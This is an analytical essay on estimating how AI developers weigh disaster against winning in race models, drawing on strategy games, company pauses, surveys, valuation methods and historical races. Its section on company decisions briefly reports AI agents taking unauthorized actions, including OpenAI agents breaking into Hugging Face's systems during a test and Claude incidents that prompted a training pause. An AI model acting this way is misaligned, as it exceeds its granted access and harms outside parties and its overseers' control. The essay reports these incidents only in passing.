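Practitioners who leave out numbers can still make quantitative claims. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies tended to put speed ahead of safety, they are making a claim about frequency, but readers can't tell how uncertain it is. Reporting a count with a wide interval would be more honest than writing "often", as long as the count is always given with its interval.

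### How many sessions a model is worth

A few sessions may give a poor estimate, but the alternative may be a prediction from theory, which could be worse. *Learning and equilibrium as useful approximations* (Erev, Roth and colleagues, 2007) proposed a way to compare the two. A theory's *equivalent number of observations* is the number of pairs of players a researcher would have to observe for their average behavior to predict a new pair's behavior as well as the theory does.

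The test used two-player games with randomly generated payoffs. Each pair played one game 500 times, and a win was worth four cents. Over the first 100 rounds, Nash equilibrium had an equivalent number below 1, so watching a single pair play gave a better prediction. Over the last 100 rounds, when players were experienced, its equivalent number rose to between 1 and 2. Simple models in which players repeat whatever has paid off had an equivalent number of just over 37 for the first 100 rounds, so a researcher would have needed to watch more than 37 pairs to predict better.

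For a yes-or-no outcome such as racing, a rough version of the calculation is easy. The average squared error of a rate from n independent sessions is p(1 − p)/n. If a model's prediction is wrong by b, its squared error is b², so the two are equally good when n = p(1 − p)/b². With a true racing rate of 60%:

| Error in the model's prediction | Sessions the model is worth |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 96 |
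| 10 points | 24 |
| 20 points | 6 |

The same calculation also lets us compare a large sample of online players with a small sample of officials. If the online players' racing rate differs from the officials' by 20 percentage points, 2,000 online players estimate the officials' rate about as accurately as six officials would. If the difference is 5 points, they do as well as nearly a hundred officials.

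The model that Fernández Domingos and Han tested does badly by this measure. Before they added a lot of noise, its predictions were so far from people's actual choices that it was worth fewer than two players at each level of risk, meaning that the choices of two people from different races would have predicted a third person's play better than the model did.

*Measuring the usefulness of statistical models* (Azriel and Rinott, 2015) explains that in a small sample, a simple model that is only approximately right may predict better than raw frequencies because it has fewer parameters to estimate. With enough data, the raw frequencies will usually predict better.

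They extended the measure to account for the data used to fit the model. Under their formula, if a model is exactly right and replaces five separate rates with two parameters, fitting it makes each observation worth two and a half. A modeler could get this benefit by using D/V and k to describe choices at five levels of risk. With only two levels, there is no gain because there are as many parameters as rates.

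The modeler can combine the model's prediction with the results of the sessions. Erev and colleagues point out that the best combination gives the two equal weight when the number of observations equals the model's equivalent number. If that number is 24 and the organisers have run 17 sessions, the sessions should get a weight of 17/41, or about 41%. If the model predicts racing in 50% of sessions and teams raced in 60%, the combined estimate is 54%.

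The modeler needs to know roughly how far off the model's predictions are. She can estimate this error for the game by comparing the predictions with new sessions, but for real governments and companies she would need to compare them with actual decisions. *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) lists how to validate wargames and the models that inform decisions as an open question, even after hundreds of games of SIGNAL.

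## Other sources for the same numbers

Supporters of strategy games can answer many of these objections by asking what else a modeler should use. The alternatives include companies' real decisions about speed and safety, the prices economists put on risks to life, polls that ask people what they would trade, and records of earlier arms races.

### What a six-week delay reveals

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced a delay in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay in which he says the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. According to Amodei, no incident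 prompted the delay.

A leading company gave up time for safety with its own money at stake. That decision is much closer to the choice in a race model than anything a volunteer does in a tabletop game.

Suppose that a delay lowers a company's chance of winning by x and its risk of disaster by y. If winning is worth V, losing 0 and disaster −D, the delay is worthwhile when yD > xV, or D/V > x/y. A company's choice to wait therefore implies a lower limit on its D/V, whereas a team's choice to play Unsafe in the invented race implied an upper limit on the team's.

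We can learn more from the length of a delay than from the decision to delay. A company that picks the best length delays until the loss from one more week would equal the gain, and at that point D/V equals x/y for the extra week. But Anthropic may not have settled on a length, because it could extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January.

Nobody outside the company knows x or y. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Amodei and the AI Futures Project could both be right, because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research, and a product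 can arrive six weeks late while progress towards dangerous capabilities hardly slows.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice between them. The percentages below are invented, and the second row is based on the assumption that the chance of winning falls in proportion to the time lost.

| What the company expects from the delay | Chance of winning lost | Risk of disaster removed | D/V is at least |
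|---|---|---|---|
| It costs six weeks of progress | 10 points | 2 points | 5 |
| It costs two and a half days of progress | 0.6 points | 2 points | 0.3 |
| It costs six weeks, and the safety work achieves little | 10 points | 0.5 points | 20 |
| Rivals wait just as long | 0 points | 2 points | 0 |

Anthropic has also committed to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving the capabilities of future models. Lifland expects this wait to matter more than the six-week delay, so the number of days announced can be a poor guide to a commitment's effect. If Anthropic kept this commitment throughout a period of rapid AI progress, it would push back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

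Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their estimate also comes from the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates are not independent.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) treats the announced 14-day wait as a measure of the company's willingness to slow down, and a pitifully small one. But Anthropic described the wait as an experiment and a first step. Amodei also proposed a law that would make all frontier companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic seems willing to slow down more if its rivals must do the same. A modeler predicting the effect of a treaty would need that longer figure, although a company gives up much less by proposing a law that may never pass than by waiting.

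### Why the same delay fits many preferences

Even the financial cost to Anthropic is hard to establish. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else in the essay, but a company that expects to profit from a delay would choose it regardless of its D/V.

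Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and moved its computers on to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that faking a pause would be risky after such a public statement, because an insider might expose it. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 additional employees off the teams that build its models, which is harder to explain as normal scheduling.

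The company's beliefs are no easier to estimate. RogerDearnaley, also commenting on the post, supposes an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if anyone else does. A company with those beliefs faces a 20% risk of disaster if it races and wins, and a 40% risk if it drops out. It should keep racing even if it places no value on winning itself, so its refusal to stop doesn't show that it cares little about disaster.

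Another commenter, Afterimage, guesses that Amodei puts the risk below 1% if his company comes first. A player who chose a sure victory over defeat by a safe rival would have a D/V of at most 4 if they believed the risk was 20%, but at most 99 if they believed it was 1%.

Publicity is part of the purpose of Anthropic's precautions, so its value is hard to separate from that of the safety work. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which visible good practice attracts staff and shames rivals into copying it. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. A delay can therefore attract enough recruits to make up for the lost time, or be worth more than the safety work done during it because a competitor also delays.

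Expected responses from rivals can also shift the estimate in the opposite direction. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition stating that no company can afford to slow down alone. If Anthropic's managers agree, they may have kept the delay short because they expected OpenAI to continue. If they expected OpenAI to slow down too, they gave up little by delaying six weeks. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models in September.

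### Other company decisions

Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (April 2025) relays the Financial Times' finding that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models. These figures cover only the time spent on testing, which isn't enough to measure the trade-off between safety and speed. A modeler would also need to know how many dangerous faults the shorter tests missed, since better tools might have let testers find the same faults faster.

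The decisions of 2026 mostly favored safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says that the company's largest planned run remained on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs.

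Anthropic made a similar choice after incidents of its own, pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to Mills and Sabin (2026) in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. The company had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

Anthropic's preferences probably did not change much over the summer, so its change of policy is better evidence that the incidents had changed its beliefs. But the incidents also changed what the public was watching, which could have affected the policy too. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, Nolan (2026) writes that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety. Nolan also reports that Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers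 to security work in April, months before it disclosed the incidents, so public attention to them can't explain all of its caution.

The timing of OpenAI's next decision raises the same doubt. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI wanted to balance that against unauthorised behavior. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due at the White House.

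Outsiders can't easily check the reasons for a pause either. 刘 (2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports suspicions that companies could use safety as an excuse when a training run has gone badly. It also notes that OpenAI's growth had disappointed investors at the time. That could have made a pause more costly, and so a stronger sign of caution, or it could have made an excuse more attractive.

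The most usable number from these episodes is the 20% compute overhead of OpenAI's new safety monitoring. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a system to catch dangerous behavior during training and testing, and the Yicai article specifies that the 20% is a share of the computing power used by the monitored activity. If a developer that skipped monitoring could do 20% more work with the same computers, and if speed rose in proportion, the speed advantage s in Han and colleagues' model would be 1.2. The model's two thresholds for the risk of a setback would then be 17% and 72%.

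However, s describes the technology, not what OpenAI wants. To estimate OpenAI's preferences from the same decision, a modeler would need to know how much risk OpenAI thought the monitoring removed.

These cases also come from only two companies and are not a representative sample of their decisions. Companies announce their pauses, while news of shortened tests tends to come from unhappy staff. If companies had mainly become more willing to publicize their caution, an analyst who counted the public cases might wrongly conclude that they had become much more cautious.

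### Putting a price on catastrophe

Economists' standard way to estimate how bad a disaster would be for the people it kills is to look at how much money people accept to take on a small risk of death, or pay to reduce one. Extra wages in dangerous jobs are one example. If 10,000 workers each need $1,000 more to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death, the group receives $10 million for one expected death, which economists call the value of a statistical life.

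Charles Jones (2025) applies this to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person. Safety spending may remove only part of the risk, so society should keep increasing it until an extra dollar per person lowers the risk by only one in ten million. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk can be justified, even if people place no value on future generations.

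He also draws a comparison with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Output per head was about $64,000 in 2020, so this came to some $2,500 per person. If that had removed the whole risk, the country would have paid about $850,000 for each life saved, less than a tenth of the standard value of a life. This is a lower limit, because Americans might have been willing to pay more, and many of them stayed at home by their own choice.

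This kind of valuation could inform D, the harm from disaster, at least as citizens see it. It can't inform V, because nobody in the calculation is trying to come first. It also extrapolates far beyond the tiny risks that the evidence covers. At a 20% risk, the same arithmetic implies that each person would pay $2 million to avoid it, which most people don't have.

A competitor may weigh the same catastrophe quite differently from a citizen. For example, a citizen who would gain $1 million if a company from her country won the race, and who values her life at $10 million, has a D/V of 10. She would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 9% to be certain of winning rather than certain of losing to a safe rival. A founder who would gain $10 billion and values her own life at $1 billion has a D/V of 0.1 if she ignores everyone else's lives, so she would accept a risk of up to 91%.

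Jones's figures are useful for deciding how much risk a competitor *should* accept on the public's behalf. A modeler who used them to predict a founder's behavior would ignore the conflict of interest that makes the race dangerous. They would better predict the behavior of a government that values its citizens' lives as the citizens themselves do.

### Asking people directly

Surveys can reach thousands of people for less than the cost of a few serious games. In *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 2025), 80% of Americans surveyed chose to have the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% chose to have AI develop as fast as possible even with fewer rules.

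The answers show that most respondents would accept some delay for the sake of safety, but not how much. The 80% would include both someone willing to accept a month's delay and someone willing to accept thirty years. The question also combines catastrophe with data security, so some respondents may have been thinking about the security of their personal data, such as bank details.

A choice experiment can estimate the exchange rate between earlier benefits and risk by stating the delay and the risk in each option. Suppose researchers offer respondents a choice between AI now with a 5% risk of catastrophe and the same AI in ten years with a 3% risk. If half pick each option, respondents value ten years of benefits about as much as avoiding two percentage points of risk. The researchers could then vary the delay and the risk, and fit the logit rule to the answers.

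A question meant to measure the value of winning has to include a rival. For example, an official could be asked to choose between her own country building the technology first with a 10% risk of disaster and a rival country building it first with a 5% risk. If she is indifferent, 0.9V − 0.1D = −0.05D, so her D/V is 18. No strategy game with published results has given its players such a clear choice.

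Such answers may not reflect people's real preferences. William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked people what they would pay to save birds from oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If respondents treated a 1% and a 5% risk of extinction the same way, the exchange rate estimated from their answers would depend mostly on which numbers the researchers chose.

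Surveys are more convincing as a source of data on beliefs. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected forecasts from 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

The wording of the question affected these answers too. Other respondents were asked about a narrower case, in which such an outcome results from humans' inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Still, a modeler who wants to know what experts believe would learn more from these answers than from watching twelve experts play a game without asking them what they believe.

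However, the public and most AI researchers don't decide when a leading company trains its next model. The few dozen people who do could answer the same questions, but they would have strong reasons to be careful about what they put in writing. If a chief executive wrote that she would accept a 10% risk of extinction, the figure could be reported in the press or used in a lawsuit.

### Earlier races

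Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Axios, compares the AI race to the Manhattan Project and warns that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The Manhattan Project also provides a rough measure of risk tolerance. Arthur Compton, one of its leaders, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million.

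But Compton gave this figure 14 years after the first test, when everyone knew that the atmosphere had not caught fire. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, maintained that such a fire was impossible. If the decision-makers agreed with him, they did not think they were taking this risk, and we cannot infer from their decision to test the bomb how much risk they would have accepted.

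The Manhattan Project also shows how historical records can help separate motives. Its scientists began by racing Germany to build the bomb. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left. The project continued, so beating Germany can't have been the only thing its leaders valued. However, the war against Japan and rivalry with the Soviet Union gave them other reasons to continue, and not every scientist knew what Rotblat knew.

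Political scientists have tried to infer many countries' preferences from their behavior. In *The War Trap Revisited*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (1985), who is not the co-author of the AGI race model, estimated governments' attitudes to risk from their alliances. He calculated how much a country's alliances exposed it to attack, then compared this with the safest and the most dangerous sets of alliances it could have had. He counted countries near the dangerous end as willing to take risks, assuming they had given up security to pursue other goals.

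This method directly estimates the risk tolerance of real governments when the stakes are very high, and it may be the closest precedent for what race modelers want. It relies on the strong assumption that governments choose their alliances freely. A small country may have dangerous alliances because no powerful neighbour would sign a safer treaty, and the method would then overestimate its tolerance for risk.

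Bueno de Mesquita's risk estimates also depend on a statistic called tau-b, which he used to compare governments' alliances and judge how far they agreed with each other. Signorino and Ritter (1999), in *Tau-b or Not Tau-b*, showed that it doesn't reliably measure how similar two countries' foreign policies are, so the risk estimates are unreliable too.

Even good estimates of this kind might not transfer to AI. Alliances last for decades and many countries form them, whereas only a few companies and governments are in the AI race. Nuclear weapons are closer to AI in their stakes, but there was only one Manhattan Project. This shortage of examples led Lakkaraju and colleagues to build a game. Archives eventually open, so historians often know more about past leaders' beliefs than anyone now knows about Anthropic's, but they usually find out too late to help with the race in question.

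### How the sources compare

| Source | Stakes | Relevance of decision-makers | Control over conditions | Sample size | Access to beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company decisions | Real | The actual competitors | None | A handful of public cases | Public statements, often with a motive |
| Economic valuation | Real, but for tiny risks | Workers and consumers | Little | Large | Usually assumed to match accident statistics |
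| Surveys and choice experiments | Imaginary | The public and experts, rarely leaders | High | Hundreds or thousands | Direct, but sensitive to wording |
| Historical races | Real | Leaders of other races | None | Few close parallels | Archives, often decades later |
| Strategy games | Mostly imaginary | Stand-ins, some with relevant experience | High in principle, low in most current games | Tens of sessions, or hundreds of a simple game | Direct, if the facilitator asks |

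Surveys are a better source than strategy games for experts' beliefs about the risk, and valuation methods are better for the harm that citizens would suffer. For the value of winning and competitors' own risk tolerance, it is closer to true that no source is better than strategy games, because the people with the relevant preferences act rarely and explain themselves selectively.

Games are better than company records and history at presenting situations that have not happened yet. Amodei, for example, believes AI can't yet build its own successor without human involvement, but may soon be able to. No company has had to decide whether to allow this while a rival was about to do the same, but players in a game can face that decision now.

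A survey could describe the same situation to far more people, but they would not face a rival who responds to their choices. Green and Armstrong found that people who only imagined their roles predicted decisions much less accurately than groups who acted them out.

Organisers can also vary one factor at a time. They could give teams Anthropic's choice about a six-week delay, telling half that the leading rival has made a binding promise to wait as well and the other half that the rival is continuing. If 80% of teams delay in the first group and 30% in the second, expectations about the rival account for a large part of the decision, at least among those players. Anthropic made its choice only once, in November 2026, so nobody can observe what it would have done if OpenAI had acted differently.

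## Using game-based estimates in a race model

Once an analyst has estimated D/V, the harm of disaster relative to the value of winning, from the players' choices, a modeler can use the estimate in four ways. These differ in how closely the players have to resemble the real competitors.

| How the estimate enters the model | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| As a single value | D/V is 0.42 | Players weigh disaster against winning as the real competitors do |
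| As a discounted probability distribution | Ten choices count as two | Somebody can say roughly how far players differ from the real competitors |
| As a range | D/V is between 0.4 and 1.4 | The real value lies somewhere in the range |
| As a direction of change | A smaller speed advantage means less racing | Players and real competitors react in the same direction |

### A single value

Entering 0.42 into the model is the simplest approach, but it is the hardest to justify. The players' preferences must match those of the real competitors, the analyst must know what risk the players believed they were running, and the preference must stay the same when the modeler changes the rules. The last condition matters because race models are usually used to work out what a new rule would do. In the paid experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the players' apparent risk aversion changed every time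 the risk did.

The same game data gave a D/V of 0.42 if players believed the stated risks and 1.43 if they believed the risks were half as high as stated. In the Armstrong race with two teams and µ at 0.5, the first value implies a 65% chance of disaster and the second a 39% chance. A modeler who enters only one value hides how much the estimated chance of disaster depends on what players believed.

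### Discounting the game data

A modeler who only partly trusts the game data can give them less weight. The standard tool is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000 for using old data, such as results from earlier clinical trials, in a new analysis.

In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an analyst starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before she sees the data. She multiplies it by the likelihood, which is how probable the data are under each value. With a power prior, she first raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. *From priors to performance* (2026) explains that the old data have no influence at 0 and count in full at 1.

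Suppose 7 of 10 teams chose Unsafe. If p is the true rate of Unsafe play, the likelihood is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³. Raising the likelihood to the power 0.2 gives p^1.4 × (1 − p)^0.6, as if there had been two choices, 1.4 of them Unsafe. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the posterior mean is (1 + 1.4)/(2 + 2), or 0.60. At full weight it would be (1 + 7)/(2 + 10), or 0.67. Discounting raises the posterior standard deviation from 13 to 22 percentage points.

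Discounting moves the estimate towards the prior, which may be the wrong direction. Here the estimate moves towards 50%, so the real competitors look more cautious than the players. If only 3 of 10 teams had chosen Unsafe, the same discount would have made the competitors look more reckless than the players. A modeler who thinks that players take too many risks because a simulated disaster does them no harm should also shift the estimate of risk-taking downwards.

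Medical statisticians often set the weight by checking how well the old data agree with the new, and *ANPP* (2024) lists several methods for this. But *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) shows that, in typical cases, an estimated weight doesn't converge to 1 as the datasets grow, even if they agree perfectly.

Race modelers have almost no new data to check against. The modeler therefore has to choose the weight, and she can base it on how far she expects the game's rate to be from the real one. If she expects a typical error of b in either direction, a reasonable weight for n independent choices is

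weight = 1/(1 + n × b²/(p(1 − p)))

If p is 0.6, giving ten choices a weight of 0.2 implies an expected error of about 30 percentage points. With the same expected error, 2,000 choices from online players should get a weight of about 0.001. A modeler who used 0.2 for both samples would treat the online one as 400 real decisions. *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss* (2026) derives a more general formula, which also depends on the size of the old sample and how much its source differs from the new one.

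Experiments within the game can help set b. If changing the game's name moves the rate by 30 points, an expected error of 5 points is too low. The modeler should fix the weight before she sees the results, ideally with advice from people who know the real competitors and have no stake in the policy. Otherwise she could adjust the weight until the model supported the policy she already favored.

### Running the model over a range

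Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed robust decision making for problems with "deep uncertainty", where people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The analyst runs the model over all plausible values of the unknown parameters, looks for the values at which a proposed policy fails, and tries to improve the policy. The aim is a policy that does reasonably well across the whole range, even if it isn't the best for any particular value.

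To apply this to the invented race, suppose a government proposes a rule that reduces the speed advantage of racing. Unsafe now wins with probability 0.5 if no disaster occurs, down from 0.6, and Safe wins with probability 0.35, up from 0.3. At a disaster risk of 0.2, the two options are worth:

- Safe: 0.35V
- Unsafe: 0.8 × 0.5V − 0.2D, which is 0.4V − 0.2D

The unsafe option is better only if 0.05V is more than 0.2D, so an actor races only if D/V is below 0.25. Without the policy, the limit was 0.9.

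| D/V | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Races | Races |
| 0.4 | Races | Holds back |
| 0.8 | Races | Holds back |
| 1.0 | Holds back | Holds back |
| 1.4 | Holds back | Holds back |

For every D/V ratio from 0.4 to 1.4, the policy leaves no actor racing, so even a very poor estimate of the ratio would support this conclusion. Calculating how many actors the policy deters requires a better estimate. If ten actors all have a ratio of 0.42, the policy stops ten races, but if they all have a ratio of 1.43, it stops none, because none of them were racing before the policy.

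These results assume that actors always pick the better option. If their choices are instead as noisy as estimated earlier (a k of 8.7), the policy would reduce Unsafe play from 70% to 43% at a ratio of 0.42, and from 28% to 11% at 1.43.

The conclusion is much more sensitive to what the actors believe about the risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts experts' estimate of a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 with Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Competitors could easily disagree by as much about the risk from a single decision to race, though neither figure measures that risk.

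| Risk that the actor believes | Races without the policy if D/V is below | Races with the policy if D/V is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.4 | 7.0 |
| 10% | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.1 |

At a believed risk of 2%, every actor with a D/V ratio between 0.4 and 1.4 races with or without the policy. Organisers who want to know whether the policy would work should therefore put more effort into learning how risky real competitors believe racing is than into refining the estimate of D/V.

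The modeler also has to keep each value of D/V with the believed risk used to estimate it. The game data fit a ratio of 0.42 with a believed risk of 20%, 1.43 with 10%, or 0.08 with 30%. If the real competitors share the players' belief about the risk, they hold back under the policy in all three cases. But if their ratio is 0.08 and they correctly believe the risk is 20%, they race.

Including 0.08 makes sense, even though few people would expect a government to mind a disaster so little. Lempert and colleagues argue that leaving out a value that turns out to matter is worse than including some impossible ones, since the analyst can remove an implausible case later.

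Their last step is to ask how likely the futures where a strategy does badly would have to be before a decision-maker should choose another one. In their study of economic growth and the environment, they tested a strategy of setting environmental targets that governments could relax if meeting them proved too expensive. It did badly in 51 of 2,278 simulated futures. Decision-makers should prefer the best alternative only if they think each of those 51 futures is nearly ten times as likely as any of the others.

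A similar calculation works for the race policy, which changes an actor's choice only if the actor's D/V is between 0.25 and 0.9. If the policy costs a quarter of what stopping a race is worth, it is worth adopting when the chance that D/V is in that range is above 25%. A minister may find it easier to judge whether the chance is above 25% than to estimate D/V.

Fixing one unknown choice at a single value can change a model's conclusion, as a dispute over terrorism insurance shows. In 2007, the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a law under which the government covered insurers' losses from very large attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the law would cost taxpayers money. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that both had assumed Congress would give nothing to uninsured property owners after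 an attack. RAND ran a model over thousands of combinations of 17 parameters, letting that compensation vary from 0 to 100% of losses. At almost any level above zero, the law saved taxpayers money.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports a similar contrast in AI policy between a conclusion and the size of its effect. The paper compares taking extra computing power for safety from customers alone with taking it from capability research as well. Customers are the better source if they will receive more than 63.5% of the computing power once a period of rapid AI progress ends. This threshold is the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%, although the benefit of the safety work falls from 24 percentage points to 11. The threshold does depend on how much service customers can lose, so a modeler would need to examine that input more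 closely.

### Directions of change

The least demanding use of a game is to test whether a change in conditions makes racing more or less common. In the invented race, the policy lowers the payoff from Unsafe relative to Safe by 0.13V, whatever D is. The model therefore predicts less racing for any D/V, and organisers can test this by running some sessions with the policy and some without. If players race just as often under the policy, that is a reason to doubt the model.

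Using game-based estimates still requires real competitors to react in the same direction as the players, which is not guaranteed. For example, the word "community" raised contributions in one country and lowered them in another.

Sometimes the direction itself depends on a preference, as with a rule that makes teams publish their capabilities. In the Armstrong race with two teams, µ at 1.5 and an enmity e between 0.5 and 1, the chance of disaster is:

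- with private knowledge: e/(1 + e)
- with public knowledge: 2e/3 − 4e²/27

The risk is the same with and without publication at an enmity of about 0.85, which corresponds to a D/V of about 0.18. Publication lowers the risk if D/V is above 0.18 and raises it if D/V is below. It would therefore lower the risk at 0.42 and 1.43 but raise it slightly at 0.08. Sessions in which players publish their capabilities would show whether publication raises or lowers the risk for those players, but the real competitors' D/V could be on the other side of 0.18.

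Some arguments about AI races depend only on how competitors rank the outcomes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) fills in a table of payoffs by hand and warns readers not to rely much on the numbers beyond their ordering. The ordering is enough to show that, on the view the paper criticizes, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Researchers could check such a ranking in a strategy game by asking teams to choose between pairs of outcomes.

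### The critical market size

A modeler could apply the same test to the critical market size in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Above this size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, which is positive in smaller markets.

The cutoff matters for policy because the effect of firms' resources on safety reverses there. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. With few competitors, they may also make it safer, because firms can do more safety work, but above the cutoff they increase the risk of doom. A government considering limits on firms' computing power would need to know which side of the cutoff the market is on.

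To find the cutoff, a modeler would need to know how much a firm gains from reaching AGI first (V) and how much it loses from doom (D), both compared with a world in which nobody builds AGI. As a rough illustration, suppose each firm in the market adds ten percentage points to the risk of doom. (In the actual model, the risk depends on how firms divide their resources, and so also on what they want.) Reaching AGI has a positive expected value as long as the risk is below 1/(1 + D/V).

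| D/V | Highest risk with a positive expected value | Largest market below the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 70% | 7 firms |
| 1.43 | 41% | 4 firms |

The market is below the cutoff under both estimates if it has four firms or fewer, and above it if it has eight or more. The estimates disagree for five, six or seven firms, so a modeler can't tell from the game data whether extra resources would help. The modeler would also need to know how quickly the risk rises with the number of firms, and can't learn that from the players.

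The D/V from the invented race isn't quite the right ratio either, because it compares winning and disaster with losing to a rival, and the cutoff needs them compared with no AGI. A firm might dread losing to a rival and still prefer that nobody build AGI at all. Suppose that, compared with no AGI, winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −3. Winning is then 2 better than losing and disaster 2 worse, so the D/V from the race would be 1. The ratio needed for the cutoff is 3, which lowers the highest acceptable risk from 50% to 25%.

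Watching players race doesn't solve this problem, because firms race on both sides of the cutoff. The facilitator could instead ask each team to choose between an enforceable ban on everyone and certainly reaching AGI first at a stated risk of catastrophe. The risk at which teams switch to the ban would directly measure the highest acceptable risk, at least for the players.

### Does a number from a game carry false authority?

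If a modeler admits she made up a value of one half, readers will ask what happens at 0.3. They are less likely to ask if she says she estimated the value from 43 games with AI experts, even if the interval around it is very wide. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, warns that relying on methods that require predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous in a fast-changing world. A precise estimate of D/V would encourage that reliance.

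Modelers can reply that a race model needs these numbers anyway, and that without game data they choose them by intuition, which readers can't inspect. Armstrong and colleagues set the payoff from disaster to zero for every team. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, this implies that a disaster affects all firms equally, but nobody measured whether it does. The weight that Gan's earlier paper gives to the commercial prize is also a guess, though the paper labels it as one.

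This reply answers critics who accept race models with assumed preferences but object to estimating those preferences from games. It doesn't address the objection from practitioners who think nobody should model these decisions with numbers. It also doesn't justify using a single value, because the modeler could use a range instead.

The online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom and other quantities. A modeler could offer a similar slider for D/V, mark the values that fit the game data, and show where the recommended policy changes.

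Game data are most useful when they contradict an assumption. A modeler who assumed that disaster is ten times as bad as winning is good would predict that no team in the invented race plays Unsafe when the risk is above 3%. Most teams played Unsafe at a risk of 20%, so the modeler would have to explain why real competitors would be so much more cautious than the players.

### What to disclose

Anyone who publishes an estimate from a strategy game should give readers enough information to recalculate it and to see whether it matters:

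- how many teams chose each option at each level of risk, and how many separate sessions and facilitators there were
- what the players believed about the risk and about their rivals or, if nobody asked, what the analyst assumed
- any victory conditions, payments or role instructions that gave players a reason to race or hold back
- who played, whom they portrayed, and which real competitors the estimate is supposed to describe
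- the estimation method and the assumed amount of choice noise, with the results of at least one other method
- any discount on the game data, who chose it and when, and what the model would conclude at weights of 0 and 1
- how well the estimate predicted choices that the analyst had not used to fit it
- the values at which the model's recommendation changes

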